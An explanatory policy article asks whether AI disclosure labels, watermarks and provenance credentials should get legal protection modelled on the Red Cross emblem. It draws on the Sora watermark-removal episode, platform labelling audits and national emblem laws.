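# Should AI disclosure labels and provenance credentials have legal protection like the Red Cross emblem?

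## The marks, the ways they are misused, and what emblem protection means

Disclosure labels, watermarks and provenance credentials are marks that show where a picture, a recording or a piece of text came from, and in particular whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system made it. The European Union, China, South Korea and California have all passed laws that require some AI-generated content to carry such marks, and camera makers and software companies also add them voluntarily. People remove these marks, counterfeit them and put them on the wrong content. Lawmakers have faced similar abuse of other signs, and their best-known response is the legal protection of the red cross on a white ground, which nobody may display without authority, in peace or in war. Whether the marks on digital content should have similar protection depends on what the marks do and how people abuse them.

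### Four marks on one photograph

During the 2024 US elections, the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) tested adding evidence of origin to its photographs. According to CEPIC's *AFP successfully tests a new technology* (2025), AFP combined a signed record, in an open-standard format, with an invisible mark in the image. Fact-checkers could use a plugin to trace a published copy back to the original. Digital Camera World's *A Nikon prototype camera has helped Agence France-Presse verify photographs* compares this to checking a film negative.

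A picture of a candidate speaking at a rally, such as AFP might have sent out that autumn, could carry four kinds of mark.

The simplest mark is a disclosure label, a visible or audible notice that AI generated or altered the content. An ordinary press photograph needs no label, but a picture desk might add one if it had used AI to extend the background, and a social network might add one without asking the desk. The label shows viewers that AI was involved but not whether the content is reliable. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) compares the European labelling scheme with the hallmarks on silver and notes that a mark can show that a spoon is only plated but not whether the soup is good. A missing label doesn't mean much either, since many AI-generated pictures have none.

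A watermark is part of the content itself. It can be visible, such as AFP's logo across the corner of an image, or invisible. An invisible watermark consists of slight changes to the pixels that the eye misses but software called a decoder can find, often even after somebody has cropped or compressed the file. It has little room for information, so it usually holds just a reference number that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. Viewers learn nothing from it without the decoder, which gives them only a probability. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), a group of Microsoft researchers, point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that decoders sometimes find watermarks that are not there and miss ones that are.

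A provenance credential is a signed record attached to the file. For the rally picture, it might give the camera model, the time of capture, the later crop, and whether anyone used an AI tool. Most of these records follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and are called Content Credentials, marked by a small "cr" icon. Few people see them. The news industry's technical standards body, IPTC (2026), reports that viewers normally need a browser plugin or a site such as LinkedIn that displays the icon. Software that reads a credential extracts what the signer recorded and checks that nobody has changed the file or the record since, but it does not examine the picture for traces of AI.

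The fourth mark, an authenticity seal, is a logo used to claim that a work is genuine or that a person made it. The closest widely used equivalent on video is YouTube's "created with a camera" notice, which Google bases on Content Credentials. A seal is the easiest of the four marks to understand because it shows a conclusion without the reasons for it. Its reliability therefore depends entirely on checks that the viewer cannot see.

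The four marks are evidence of a picture's origin, but none of them establishes whether the picture is true, so viewers have to judge that themselves. If the campaign bused in its crowd, or a website runs the photograph with the wrong town in the caption, the photograph is still a real camera image and its credential is still valid. Young and colleagues say that a validated credential does not prove that the content is true, and that how much to believe it depends on how much one trusts the signer.

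### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature, based on the same mathematics that secures online banking, gives the credential one strength that a label or a logo lacks. The signing software first computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash. The software then computes the signature from the hash, the claims about the file and a secret number called the private key. A viewer's software can use the matching public key, which anyone may have, to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this record and that the picture is the one they signed.

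A public key is only a number, so a certificate is needed to connect it with a name. The certificate is a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular organisation or product, issued by a certificate authority, a company that checks who its customers are. Verifying software accepts the certificate if the issuer is on a trust list, a published list of accepted issuers. If someone steals the private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, and software that checks for revocation will stop trusting it.

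All this protects the record against alteration after signing, but it doesn't ensure that the record is accurate. Young and colleagues note that a credential may contain arbitrary claims, either entered at the start or added later by signing the file again.

### Five misuses

Stripping, the removal of a mark, takes the least skill. A screenshot discards a credential, and ordinary editing tools can remove a visible watermark. Young and colleagues cite recent research that removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Stripping the mark from an AI-generated picture harms the people who take it for real and anyone it depicts. If someone strips the credential from AFP's rally photograph, the agency and its photographer lose their evidence of its origin.

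But most stripping is probably innocent. Many platforms discard attached data whenever a user uploads a file. LinkedIn shows the "cr" icon but serves a copy of the image without the credential. IPTC calls the C2PA record "removable by design" and advises publishers to strip credentials before publication and sign the files again, so that the time and place of a shot do not expose a source. A law that punished all removal would therefore penalize newsrooms that follow this advice.

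Forging means making a mark appear to come from a source that did not issue it. This is trivial with visible marks. It is harder with an invisible watermark, though an attacker can sometimes copy the pattern from one picture into another, so that the decoder finds a valid reference number that leads to the wrong record. Digital signatures are hard to forge directly, but Young and colleagues describe how an attacker can sign a fake with a stolen certificate. The attacker generates a picture with AI, strips its marks, takes a screen capture, and signs the capture with a certificate stolen from somebody's device, adding the claim that a camera took it. Until someone reports the theft, verifying software may well accept the result. This harms both the viewers and the certificate's rightful owner, whose name is attached to the fake.

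False AI labelling marks genuine content as AI-generated. Someone could do this deliberately to discredit the rally photograph by using an AI editor to erase a paper cup from the edge of the stage. The editor would then attach a credential correctly stating that an AI tool changed part of the image, and perhaps a watermark too. A careful verification site would show the original and the altered region, so readers could see that the change hardly matters. A cruder site would show only "AI". False labelling can also be accidental. In 2024, Meta put its "Made with AI" label on real photographs, including the photographer Pete Souza's, as heise's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* reports.

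A false AI label on a real picture harms the photographer and anyone who needs the picture to be believed, such as a witness who filmed an atrocity on a phone. It also gives the person caught on camera an excuse. Errors by AI-detection software already provide the same excuse without any label. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five detection tools for the news-rating company NewsGuard. Overall, the tools wrongly identified real images as AI-generated 13.33 percent of the time, and one did so 40 percent of the time. A ban on false labels would therefore solve only part of the problem.

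Someone can imitate a mark without attacking any technology, by pasting a drawing of the "cr" icon into the corner of a picture. To somebody scrolling past, the picture seems to have a credential. Clicking the icon would reveal that there is nothing behind it, but few people click. Young and colleagues propose public education as the remedy for this kind of misuse, conceding that engineering can do little against it. The copy deceives viewers and also harms people who took the trouble to obtain real credentials, because each fake icon makes the real one less credible.

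In the fifth misuse, somebody uses a genuine mark to imply more than it means. A campaign might circulate a staged photograph and claim that its credentials "verify" the event. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers without judging the quality or truth of their reporting, but a propagandist who got onto the list could present membership as an endorsement. In these cases the file contains no false statement that a court could point to. The misuse harms viewers who believe the claim. It also harms people whose honest pictures have no marks, because the more people treat marks as proof of truth, the more suspicious unmarked pictures look. IPTC expects content without credentials to meet growing suspicion, and Young and colleagues worry that it will.

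### What emblem protection consists of

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal have equal status, and each shows that medical staff, buildings and vehicles are protected from attack under the law of war. The emblems do not create that protection. A hospital without one is just as protected but harder to recognise, as Emanuela-Chiara Gillard points out in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (2026), a research paper for the London institute Chatham House. Similarly, a genuine photograph is still genuine without a credential.

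The law adds control over the sign itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has drafted a template for national legislation, the *Model law concerning the use and the protection of the emblem*. The template and the Geneva Conventions, the treaties behind it, provide six features against which to measure any other mark.

1. The law reserves the sign. The model law covers the three emblems, their names and certain signals, and it obliges registries to refuse trademarks that contain them without entitlement.
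2. An authority decides who may show it. For military medical services this is the defence ministry, for civilian hospitals the health ministry. The default is refusal: ICRC's *Misuse (of the emblem)* defines misuse as any use that humanitarian law does not expressly authorise.
3. Misuse is unlawful without proof that it deceived anyone. Article 53 of the First Geneva Convention, which appears in ICRC's *Emblem*, prohibits unauthorised use "whatever the object of such use". A pharmacy with a red cross over its door is in breach even if no customer has ever mistaken it for a field hospital. The model law does require that the offender acted wilfully. Its drafters reason that soldiers will respect the sign better in war if the state has guarded it in peacetime.
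4. Imitations count. The model law extends the ban to any sign that "might lead to confusion", so changing the shape a little is no defence.
5. Penalties can be criminal. Ordinary misuse can bring a fine or imprisonment, and the authorities may seize the marked goods. At the far end, anyone who uses the emblem to trick an enemy and thereby causes death or serious injury commits a war crime, and at that level intent to deceive does become part of the offence.
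6. States must enforce the rules, under a treaty. ICRC's *Obligations of all parties to the conflict* includes a duty to pass domestic legislation that prevents and represses misuse.

The last feature is weaker in practice than on paper. Gillard reports that an expert consultation in 2024 found most states had not made clear which authority supervises the emblem in wartime. Governments have been fairly active in pursuing pharmacies and other businesses that misuse the emblem, but an earlier ICRC study found no case of a government stepping in to end misuse by civilian medical facilities during a conflict.

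Some signs have only some of these features. The Paris Convention, the main treaty on industrial property, requires its members to keep state emblems, official hallmarks and imitations of them out of other people's trademarks. But according to the text in WIPO's *Marks*, the rule on hallmarks applies only to goods of the same or a similar kind, and each country chooses its own "appropriate measures".

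### The question and the possible answers

One option is to treat misuse of AI labels and provenance credentials like misuse of the red cross. The law would choose a sign, reserve it, and punish anyone who shows it without permission. Young and colleagues want regulators to back a single standardised visible mark because viewers now see a different one on every platform. Some governments could build on existing law. India's *The Emblems and Names (Prevention of Improper Use) Act, 1950* applies its prohibitions to a schedule of signs that the central government can amend, and New Zealand's *Flags, Emblems, and Names Protection Act 1981* protects several kinds of emblems, including commercial ones. This approach suits an icon better than a watermark, which has no visible shape for the law to reserve.

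A narrower law would leave the sign open to everyone and make particular acts an offence, such as removing a label to deceive people or knowingly attaching a false one. China already forbids people to delete, alter or conceal certain AI labels. Nobody would need a licence to label their own work honestly, and the offence could cover watermarks and signed records as well as icons.

The remaining option is to pass no new law about the marks and rely on trademark, consumer and fraud law. The owner of a logo can sue over a lookalike, and prosecutors can charge a swindler who used a fake credential to sell something. DLA Piper's lawyers also expect private claims from people who say that unlabelled content deceived or harmed them. But in most of these cases someone has to show confusion, deception or loss, which emblem protection does not require.

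## The Sora watermark: marks removed from fake video and added to real video

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns a written description into a short, realistic video, along with an app for making and sharing the clips. The company put several kinds of marks on the videos, so what happened to them over the following months is a useful test of how such marks survive ordinary use.

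OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that every video would carry a visible watermark and a C2PA provenance credential at launch, and that it kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. The watermark, a small cartoon cloud with eyes, moved around the frame, which made it harder to crop out than a logo in a fixed corner. But in its *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI committed to the moving watermark only for videos downloaded from the Sora website or app.

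### Removal within a week

Websites that removed Sora's cloud watermark appeared within about a week of Sora 2's release. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* describes half a dozen of them. The technology news site tried three, and each removed the watermark in seconds. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images, told 404 Media that this was predictable because people had defeated the visible watermarks on earlier models within hours. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reports that removal tutorials were easy to find on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. A free tool described in NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* took longer, about four minutes.

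Removing the watermark sometimes left traces. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos online, told Axios to look for a "spongy block" where the logo had been, but said some tools did a nearly perfect job on simple videos.

Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that some tools also broke the C2PA credential. She pointed to a clip of a woman proposing to a stranger on a subway train. One copy without the logo had almost 5 million likes on TikTok. Both Tobac and Farid still want companies to use watermarks. Tobac thinks they work against casual posters but not persistent ones, which seems a fair reading of what happened.

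### Videos that never had the logo

OpenAI itself supplied some Sora videos without the watermark. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that videos made through Sora's API, which lets developers call the model from their own programs, had neither the watermark nor the credential. Subscribers to the "pro" plan could also download some videos without the watermark. A forum post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, gives the price of that plan as $200 a month. Its writer also tested the credentials and concluded that OpenAI's claim to attach one to every video was false, though The Washington Post did find one on the clip it made.

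OpenAI did not answer questions from 404 Media or The Washington Post. At launch, it said that "all outputs" carried the visible mark, but by 23 March 2026 it said in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that "many outputs" did. Only videos made from photographs of real people would always have a watermark when users shared them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported on a clip in which a speaker berates the police for arresting people over words. OpenAI said it had banned the clip's maker and that it acts when people misrepresent where a video came from.

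The day after OpenAI published the softer wording, news came that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to a shortage of computing power. The website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the end date for the API. Clips that people had already downloaded remain in circulation, some with the watermark and some without it.

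### AI logos on genuine footage

The opposite misuse, putting an AI logo on a real recording, is much less documented, even though a visible logo is easy to copy. Fact-checkers had considered this possibility before Sora 2 existed. In June 2025 Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, examined a clip with the logo of Veo, Google's video generator. It did not treat the logo as proof that the clip was AI-generated, because anyone could have added it afterwards. It confirmed the clip's origin through Google's image search, which returned a record that the video was "Made with Google AI".

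The public had no equivalent way to check a Sora video. OpenAI kept its detector for internal use, and the public checking tool it now offers accepts images and audio but not video. So if someone added a forged Sora cloud watermark to a real recording, which took only a few minutes, the owner would have had trouble proving the recording was real.

In Microsoft's report on media integrity, Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for tricks that make real content look synthetic, as with the paper cup erased from the rally photograph, or synthetic content look real. To find out when a checking tool can be trusted, they assumed that a company had generated a file on its own secure servers and protected it with a signed credential, an invisible watermark, and a fingerprint, which is a numerical summary of the picture that software can look up in a database. They worked through 60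 combinations of results that a checker might get after various edits and attacks.

Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file still has a valid credential that matches it exactly, or its watermark leads to a stored credential that does. A visible logo doesn't help in either case. A watermark that survives on an edited copy doesn't help either, because the copy no longer matches the stored record. Young and colleagues advise companies to show the public only high-confidence results and to keep the weaker ones for forensic investigators, who can weigh them against other evidence. They also suggest that platforms could automatically compare a visible mark with the signed record behind it. That would expose a forged logo on a file with a sound credential. It would do little for a witness's phone video that has no credential, and they concede that most files will lack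 one until the standard spreads. Microsoft co-founded the coalition behind the standard, so it has an interest in promoting this remedy, but the concession goes against that interest.

Genuine videos of the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis show him holding a phone before agents tackled him. A distorted AI version of the scene also circulated, and PolitiFact found that it carried SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add. The fact-checkers thought somebody might have asked an AI tool to "enhance" a screenshot. The watermark was accurate, but a viewer who learned only that the picture was AI-generated could easily have concluded that the event was invented too.

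Errors in the checking tools can have the same effect. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot three times about one image that the White House had published. Gemini first said that SynthID showed AI alteration, then called the image an authentic photograph without running the SynthID check, and finally ran the check and reported no sign of Google's AI. Six months later a fact-checker at Lead Stories found a similar fault with video. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) reports that the chatbot contradicted its earlier result for the same file and, under certain conditions, consistently produced both false positives and false negatives.

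### What the platforms kept and showed

A credential can only help viewers if the site where they see the video keeps it. The Washington Post tested whether sites do this in October 2025, using a single Sora clip. Its reporters confirmed that the file had a credential, which included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted the clip on eight social platforms with default settings.

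All eight platforms discarded the credential. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to click on the description to find its notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. The test was small, with one clip posted once per platform, but bad luck is unlikely to explain all eight failures. TikTok and LinkedIn had committed to labeling AI-generated video with the help of Content Credentials, while Meta and Pinterest had committed to this only for images. *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, quotes Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation as saying that the social media companies "should have been prepared".

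The publication Indicator then ran two larger audits. Over three weeks that autumn, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent, followed by YouTube with about half and TikTok with about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

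IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that in March LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, an improvement that the averages hide. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some pictures from Meta's own generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube recognised none. Meta's generator records AI origin in a standard metadata field, and the other platforms evidently were not acting on it. So part of the gap comes from companies marking files in different ways, and a shared format could close that part without anybody being punished.

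These audits used test posts. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, examined search results instead. About half of the content with AI imagery on TikTok had a label, compared with 23 percent on Instagram, but the Instagram sample was only 13 posts, too few to conclude much. The audits also measured only what platforms did with the marks, and the tools for finding a mark independently are weaker still. In August 2026 Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of them.

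### What viewers made of the marks

Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way of telling people it was fake, according to The Washington Post. That supports having labels, but their effect may differ in a busy feed, where a label competes with everything else on the screen.

Viewers often overlooked Sora's cloud watermark. Futurism describes a fake clip of a protester harassing a member of the US National Guard and getting pepper-sprayed, which drew over 40 million views and nearly 1.5 million likes on Instagram. Most commenters seemed not to notice the watermark. Comments are a poor sample of viewers, since people who spotted the logo may have scrolled on, but the clip clearly misled many people even with its mark in place. NBC News found a similar pattern in 21 fake videos about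 the war in Ukraine, according to Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*. At least half showed the Sora logo, which was partly hidden in some cases.

Chatbots, which many people now use to check whether a video is real, depended heavily on the same logo. In January 2026 NewsGuard showed Sora videos to several of them, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Without the watermark, the chatbots failed to identify 78 to 95 percent of the videos as AI-generated. ChatGPT found no sign of AI in one that falsely claimed that phones in the UK now come with a digital ID installed. When the watermark was present, the chatbots mostly seemed to rely on it. If so, a forged logo on a real recording would probably fool them into calling it AI-generated.

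A missing label can also mislead. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and no real picture is labelled as AI. If the platform labels 15 out of every 105 AI pictures, as Instagram did in the March audit, about 46 percent of the unlabelled pictures are AI-generated. Without any labels the share would be 50 percent, so a missing label is little evidence that a picture is real. At LinkedIn's labelling rate of 67 percent, the share falls to about 25 percent. An unlabelled picture is then more likely to be genuine, which makes stripping the label from a fake more rewarding. Because this incentive grows as labelling improves, there is reason to take removal seriously even while the platforms are performing badly.

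How far viewers reason this way is uncertain. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion article for Time, argues that such tools may leave people worse off by creating false confidence in content marked as genuine. Young and colleagues describe a way to exploit this kind of confidence without altering the picture. Most cameras write the date into the file as unsigned data, so an attacker can change it to make a photograph of today's event seem years old, or a past catastrophe seem to be happening now. A site that displays the date as if it were verified then makes the false date more believable.

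People also come to doubt real video that carries no mark. In the Axios article, Carrasco illustrates this with the athlete Travis Nguyen's real parkour videos. Young and colleagues cite reporting from Iran on how suspicion of AI and the results of AI checks help people dismiss authentic material. Bandara fears that people will come to distrust all video until someone has authenticated it.

### Which of these failures an offence would reach

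Laws protecting the Red Cross emblem control who may display it. Most of the documented abuse of Sora's watermark consisted of removing it, so a law modelled on emblem protection would miss the most common misuse unless lawmakers also banned removal. Such a ban belongs to the narrower kind of law that punishes particular acts.

The obvious first targets of such a ban would be the removal sites, because they advertised openly and a few operators served many users. Proving a case against an individual user would be harder. The owner of a Sora video without a logo could say that it came from the developer version or a pro account, and the prosecutor would have to show that it once had a logo. OpenAI's internal search tools might provide the evidence, but only OpenAI could run them.

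The emblem model suits forged logos much better. Someone who films police violence and then finds a copy online with a Sora cloud in the corner may be unable to prove any loss or deception, but a rule against showing the mark without authority would still apply to the forger. It is harder to decide which mark to protect, because the cloud belonged to one company, which has since withdrawn the app and has less reason to police its logo. A state could reserve the logo of every video generator and keep the list up to date, or reserve a single common mark and require companies to use it. Few forgeries are known, so the case for protection rests more on how easy forgery is and how badly it could hurt a witness than on how often it has happened.

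Neither rule would have changed much in the audits. In Indicator's first test, 347 of 516 posts did not get a correct label, and the auditors had not tried to hide anything. A platform that discards a credential has literally removed a mark, but a ban that required intent to deceive would not cover the platform, and a ban without that requirement would also cover careful newsrooms. A duty to keep and display the marks fits the problem more closely. Young and colleagues report that California will impose one on large platforms from January 2027. The unmarked videos from the API are a reason to put a similar duty on AI developers, though Farid doubts that even this would be enough, because he thinks someone will eventually release a comparable model without any safeguards.

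The hardest cases to bring under any offence are those where the mark was visible but people overlooked it, as hardly anybody noticed the logo in the pepper-spray clip. A ban on concealing labels could apply to whoever covered the logo on some of the fake Ukrainian videos. It would not apply to the people who posted the others with the logo in plain view, even if they hoped that nobody would notice it.

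## The Red Cross emblem

A ban on displaying a sign without authority would cover anyone who forges an AI logo. The red cross is the best-known sign protected by such a ban. Governments agreed to the ban because soldiers have to act on the red cross before they can check whether its bearer is entitled to it, not to protect a brand.

### Why the law reserves the sign

Soldiers who see a red cross on a truck should hold their fire. They may be hundreds of metres away, with seconds to decide and no way of looking inside. The ICRC's casebook on the law of war explains that medical staff can work on a battlefield only if they form a separate category of people who never take part in the fighting, who care for all the wounded without discrimination, and who are identified by an emblem. A soldier who respects the emblem trusts that the strangers displaying it meet these conditions.

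If a squad hides in a marked ambulance, drives up to an enemy position and opens fire, the trick may work once. But the survivors, and everyone they tell, then have a reason to shoot at the next ambulance, whose crew did nothing wrong. Case Matrix Network, a legal resource on proving international crimes, quotes a comment on a similar case, in which prosecutors accused a man of firing at American soldiers from an enemy ambulance that displayed the emblem. The writer found it hard to imagine a more flagrant misuse, since the emblem protected the ambulance's crew and nobody had attacked them.

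The stakes are usually lower for AI labels than for the Red Cross emblem, because people who doubt a label on a video can wait, look for other footage or ask a fact-checker. The main exception is when someone marks a witness's real recording as AI-generated.

Restricting who may display the emblem doesn't make combatants respect it. After the Taliban attacked medical vehicles and staff, Danish forces in Afghanistan thought their medics would be safer without the emblem and recommended that they stop showing it, according to Emanuela-Chiara Gillard's paper for Chatham House. In some other recent conflicts, armed forces and medical organisations have left their vehicles unmarked for fear of drawing fire. A penalty for unauthorised display would not have helped, because the emblems under attack were genuine.

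### Who may show it

Article 38 of the First Geneva Convention (*1949 Geneva Convention I*, Centre for International Law, Singapore, 1949) keeps the red cross on a white ground as the sign of the armed forces' medical services, and also recognises the red crescent and the red lion and sun for countries that already used them. Nobody has used the lion and sun since Iran switched to the red crescent in 1980, according to ICRC's *Study on the Use of the Emblems* (2011). A 2005 protocol added the red crystal.

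Under Article 44, nobody may use these emblems, or the words "Red Cross" and "Geneva Cross", except to protect or indicate the medical units, staff and equipment that the Geneva Conventions cover. The article's exceptions, mostly for the Red Cross organisations, are the source of the distinction between protective and indicative use.

Protective use means marking a field hospital or an ambulance so that enemy forces on land, at sea and in the air can see it and hold their fire. Indicative use only shows that a person or thing has a link with the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, as when a volunteer wears the emblem at a blood drive. National Societies, such as the American Red Cross, may use it this way in peacetime, under their own country's law. In wartime the indicative emblem must be comparatively small and may not appear on armlets or roofs, because a pilot could otherwise mistake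 a fundraising office for a hospital.

Military authorities direct the display of the protective emblem on their own medical services under Article 39 of the First Geneva Convention. Article 42 allows the flag only over units entitled to protection, and only with the military's consent. For civilian hospitals, the authority is often the health ministry. National Societies decide many cases of indicative use, where the emblem shows a link to the Red Cross or Red Crescent. In peacetime they can also, as an exceptional measure, permit the emblem on ambulances and aid stations run by others, if the treatment is free.

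A flag is easy to copy, so the Convention backs it with documents. Under Article 40, permanent medical staff wear an armlet issued and stamped by the military authority and carry an identity card with their name, rank, service number and photograph, a signature or fingerprints, and an embossed stamp. The warring parties tell each other which model of card they use, and nobody may confiscate the cards, even from prisoners. The card works much like the certificate behind a digital signature, which connects a key with a name. But an enemy soldier can inspect it only at a checkpoint or after a capture, which is too late to help the soldier decide whether to shoot, so the visible sign needs strong legal protection. Someone who sees a "cr" icon on a photograph can, at least in principle, check the signed record before believing the photograph. If people do check, the icon depends less on criminal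 penalties than the red cross does.

The law is often unclear about how a civilian hospital gets permission to use the emblem. In *Legal Frameworks Governing Emblems, Signs and Symbols*, Stacy, Wouters and colleagues (2023) surveyed the law of 23 countries for the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law. Only the reports on Poland, Colombia and Mexico described fairly concrete steps for getting permission to show it in wartime. Mexico's defence ministry must answer applications in writing within six business days, and Colombia requires a register of authorised staff, units and vehicles. South Africa's law only lets the health minister make regulations, which the researchers could not find. Nearly all the countries had rules against misuse. If a government restricted the use of an AI icon but was as vague about how to get permission, honest publishers could break the law with no practical way to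 comply.

### From shop sign to war crime

Article 53 is the broadest rule, and a pharmacy breaks it by hanging a red cross over its door. It covers individuals and organisations, public or private, however long ago they adopted the sign. Article 54 obliges governments to prevent and repress these abuses, and to change their law if it is inadequate.

The Convention has stricter rules for the worst violations, which it calls grave breaches. Article 49 requires governments to make these breaches crimes, search for suspects of any nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another country that has a case against them. Article 50's list of grave breaches includes acts such as wilful killing and torture of protected people, but not misuse of the emblem. So in 1949 governments had to suppress misuse of the emblem, but they had no duty to search for offenders regardless of nationality.

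That changed with Additional Protocol I of 1977, which governs wars between states. Three of its articles matter here.

- Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading adversaries to believe that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, and intending to betray that belief.
- Article 38 prohibits improper use of the emblem, whether or not it harms anyone.
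- Article 85 makes perfidious use of the emblem a grave breach if it causes death or serious injury.

An ambulance crew that carries ammunition under the emblem is using it improperly, even if the ministry authorised the emblem. Gillard says this concealment is not perfidy, because the crew is not exploiting the enemy's trust in order to kill, injure or capture them. If the crew drives up to a checkpoint and opens fire, that is perfidy, and if a soldier at the checkpoint dies, the crew has committed a grave breach.

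The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes improper use of the emblem a war crime in international armed conflicts if it results in death or serious personal injury. According to the court's list of the elements of each crime, the use must also have been for "combatant purposes", meaning purposes directly related to the fighting and not medical or religious ones. Article 53 of the First Geneva Convention, which covers misuse by businesses such as pharmacies, requires neither the harm nor the combatant purpose.

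National penalties rise in the same way. French law, as Stacy and colleagues describe it, has four levels:

| Misuse in French law | Maximum or range of penalty |
|---|---|
| Using a sign that resembles the emblem | 6 months in prison and a fine of €7,500 |
| Misusing the emblem itself | 1 year and €15,000 |
| Using either to prepare or facilitate another offence | 3 years and €45,000 |
| Misuse that amounts to a war crime | 20 to 30 years |

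The third level would suit AI marks well. Someone who attached a forged credential to a fake photograph to sell it would face a heavier penalty than someone who added an icon to a picture for decoration, and the court would not need to decide how much the mark had contributed to the loss.

Penalties for misusing the emblem vary widely between countries. In Lithuania, a private individual can be fined as little as €30 for a first offence. El Salvador's emblem law sets a prison term of five to ten years and extends to company executives who were merely negligent. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the fine under a 1912 decree still in force is worth less than a dollar, though the criminal code allows the death penalty for war crimes involving the emblem. The Geneva Conventions let each country set its own penalties. A treaty on AI labels that did the same could result in trivial penalties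 for forgers in some countries and excessive ones for careless publishers in others.

### Enforcement in the United States, Britain and France

The American criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. 706, contains two offences. One covers people who display the red cross fraudulently to make others believe they belong to the American Red Cross or act for it. The other, which doesn't mention fraud, covers anyone who uses the emblem, an imitation or the name without being the American Red Cross, one of its authorised employees or agents, or a medical authority of the armed forces. Both carry a fine, up to six months in prison, or both, whereas a military commission can impose up to 20 years for misuse in war.

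Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957 also makes misuse an offence, but the trademark registry handles much of the daily enforcement. In 2018 it decided that the "+" in an application for "Turmeric+" resembled the red cross too closely. Applicants need consent from the Ministry of Defence to register an exact copy of the emblem, and from the Secretary of State to register a similar sign or a copy combined with other elements. In either case the government also consults the British Red Cross. Most other misuse in Britain seems to end with a letter from the British Red Cross and no court case. Stacy and colleagues report the same of Sweden.

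In France, letters don't always stop misuse of the emblem. A former partner of the French Red Cross had lawfully displayed the emblem and name on its clothing-donation bins, but it kept them there after the agreement ended, and in 2018 a court in Grasse ordered it to stop. Software companies whose right to use an AI icon expired would be in a similar position, but the icon would also be on millions of files they no longer controlled.

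Courts have found it hard to say what counts as an imitation. Polish judges refused a trademark that showed a polar bear in front of a red cross, even though the cross was only part of the picture. The Spanish Supreme Court accepted one in which a blue tower partly covered a red cross. A US appeals court decided in 2019 that a storm-shelter logo was not "made or colored in imitation" of the emblem. In Brazil, a court allowed a company to keep its symbol partly because the public already knew it and removing it would have been expensive. These disputes all concerned a simple shape in a single colour. An AI icon made of letters would probably cause more disputes, because many businesses already have the same initials.

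The survey also found that countries often spread the relevant provisions across criminal, military, trademark and civil law. This is not necessarily harmful, since misusing the emblem on a shop sign and misusing it to commit a war crime belong in different codes. But Stacy and colleagues think misuse is more likely to go unpunished where a country has only piecemeal provisions, where it has a single provision limited to one area, such as trademarks, or where it is unclear which agency is responsible.

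The researchers give no figures for complaints or prosecutions, and their questionnaire did not ask for any. It did ask for court rulings, but many countries seemed to have none. Most of the rulings they found were about trademarks, and the emblem laws were very rarely the centre of a case. This could mean that criminal enforcement is rare, that a polite letter usually stops misuse, or that the cases were hard to find. The researchers spent about fifteen hours on each country and had trouble getting legal materials in places such as Nigeria and Iraq.

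### Johnson & Johnson v. American National Red Cross

The best-documented American dispute did not involve an impostor. It was between two organisations that both had a legal right to the red cross.

Johnson & Johnson began using the red cross on its products in 1887, before Congress chartered the American Red Cross in 1900 and before any American law reserved the emblem. Congress prohibited new commercial users in 1905 and reworded the ban and its exception in 1910. Anyone who had lawfully used the emblem before 5 January 1905 could continue, but only for the same purpose and the same class of goods.

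Exceptions for prior users are common in emblem law. The 1949 Convention let countries that had not joined its 1929 predecessor give existing users up to three years to stop, unless the use would appear in wartime to confer protection. The United States ratified the Convention with a reservation that let its pre-1905 users continue indefinitely, but not on aircraft, ships, vehicles, buildings or the ground. A company covered by the reservation can keep a red cross on its bandage boxes but not on its factory roof, where a pilot would look for the emblem. France and Lithuania later made exceptions for businesses that had used the red crystal before it became a protected sign. A government that reserved an AI icon now would have to decide whether to do the same for the companies and newsrooms that already display it.

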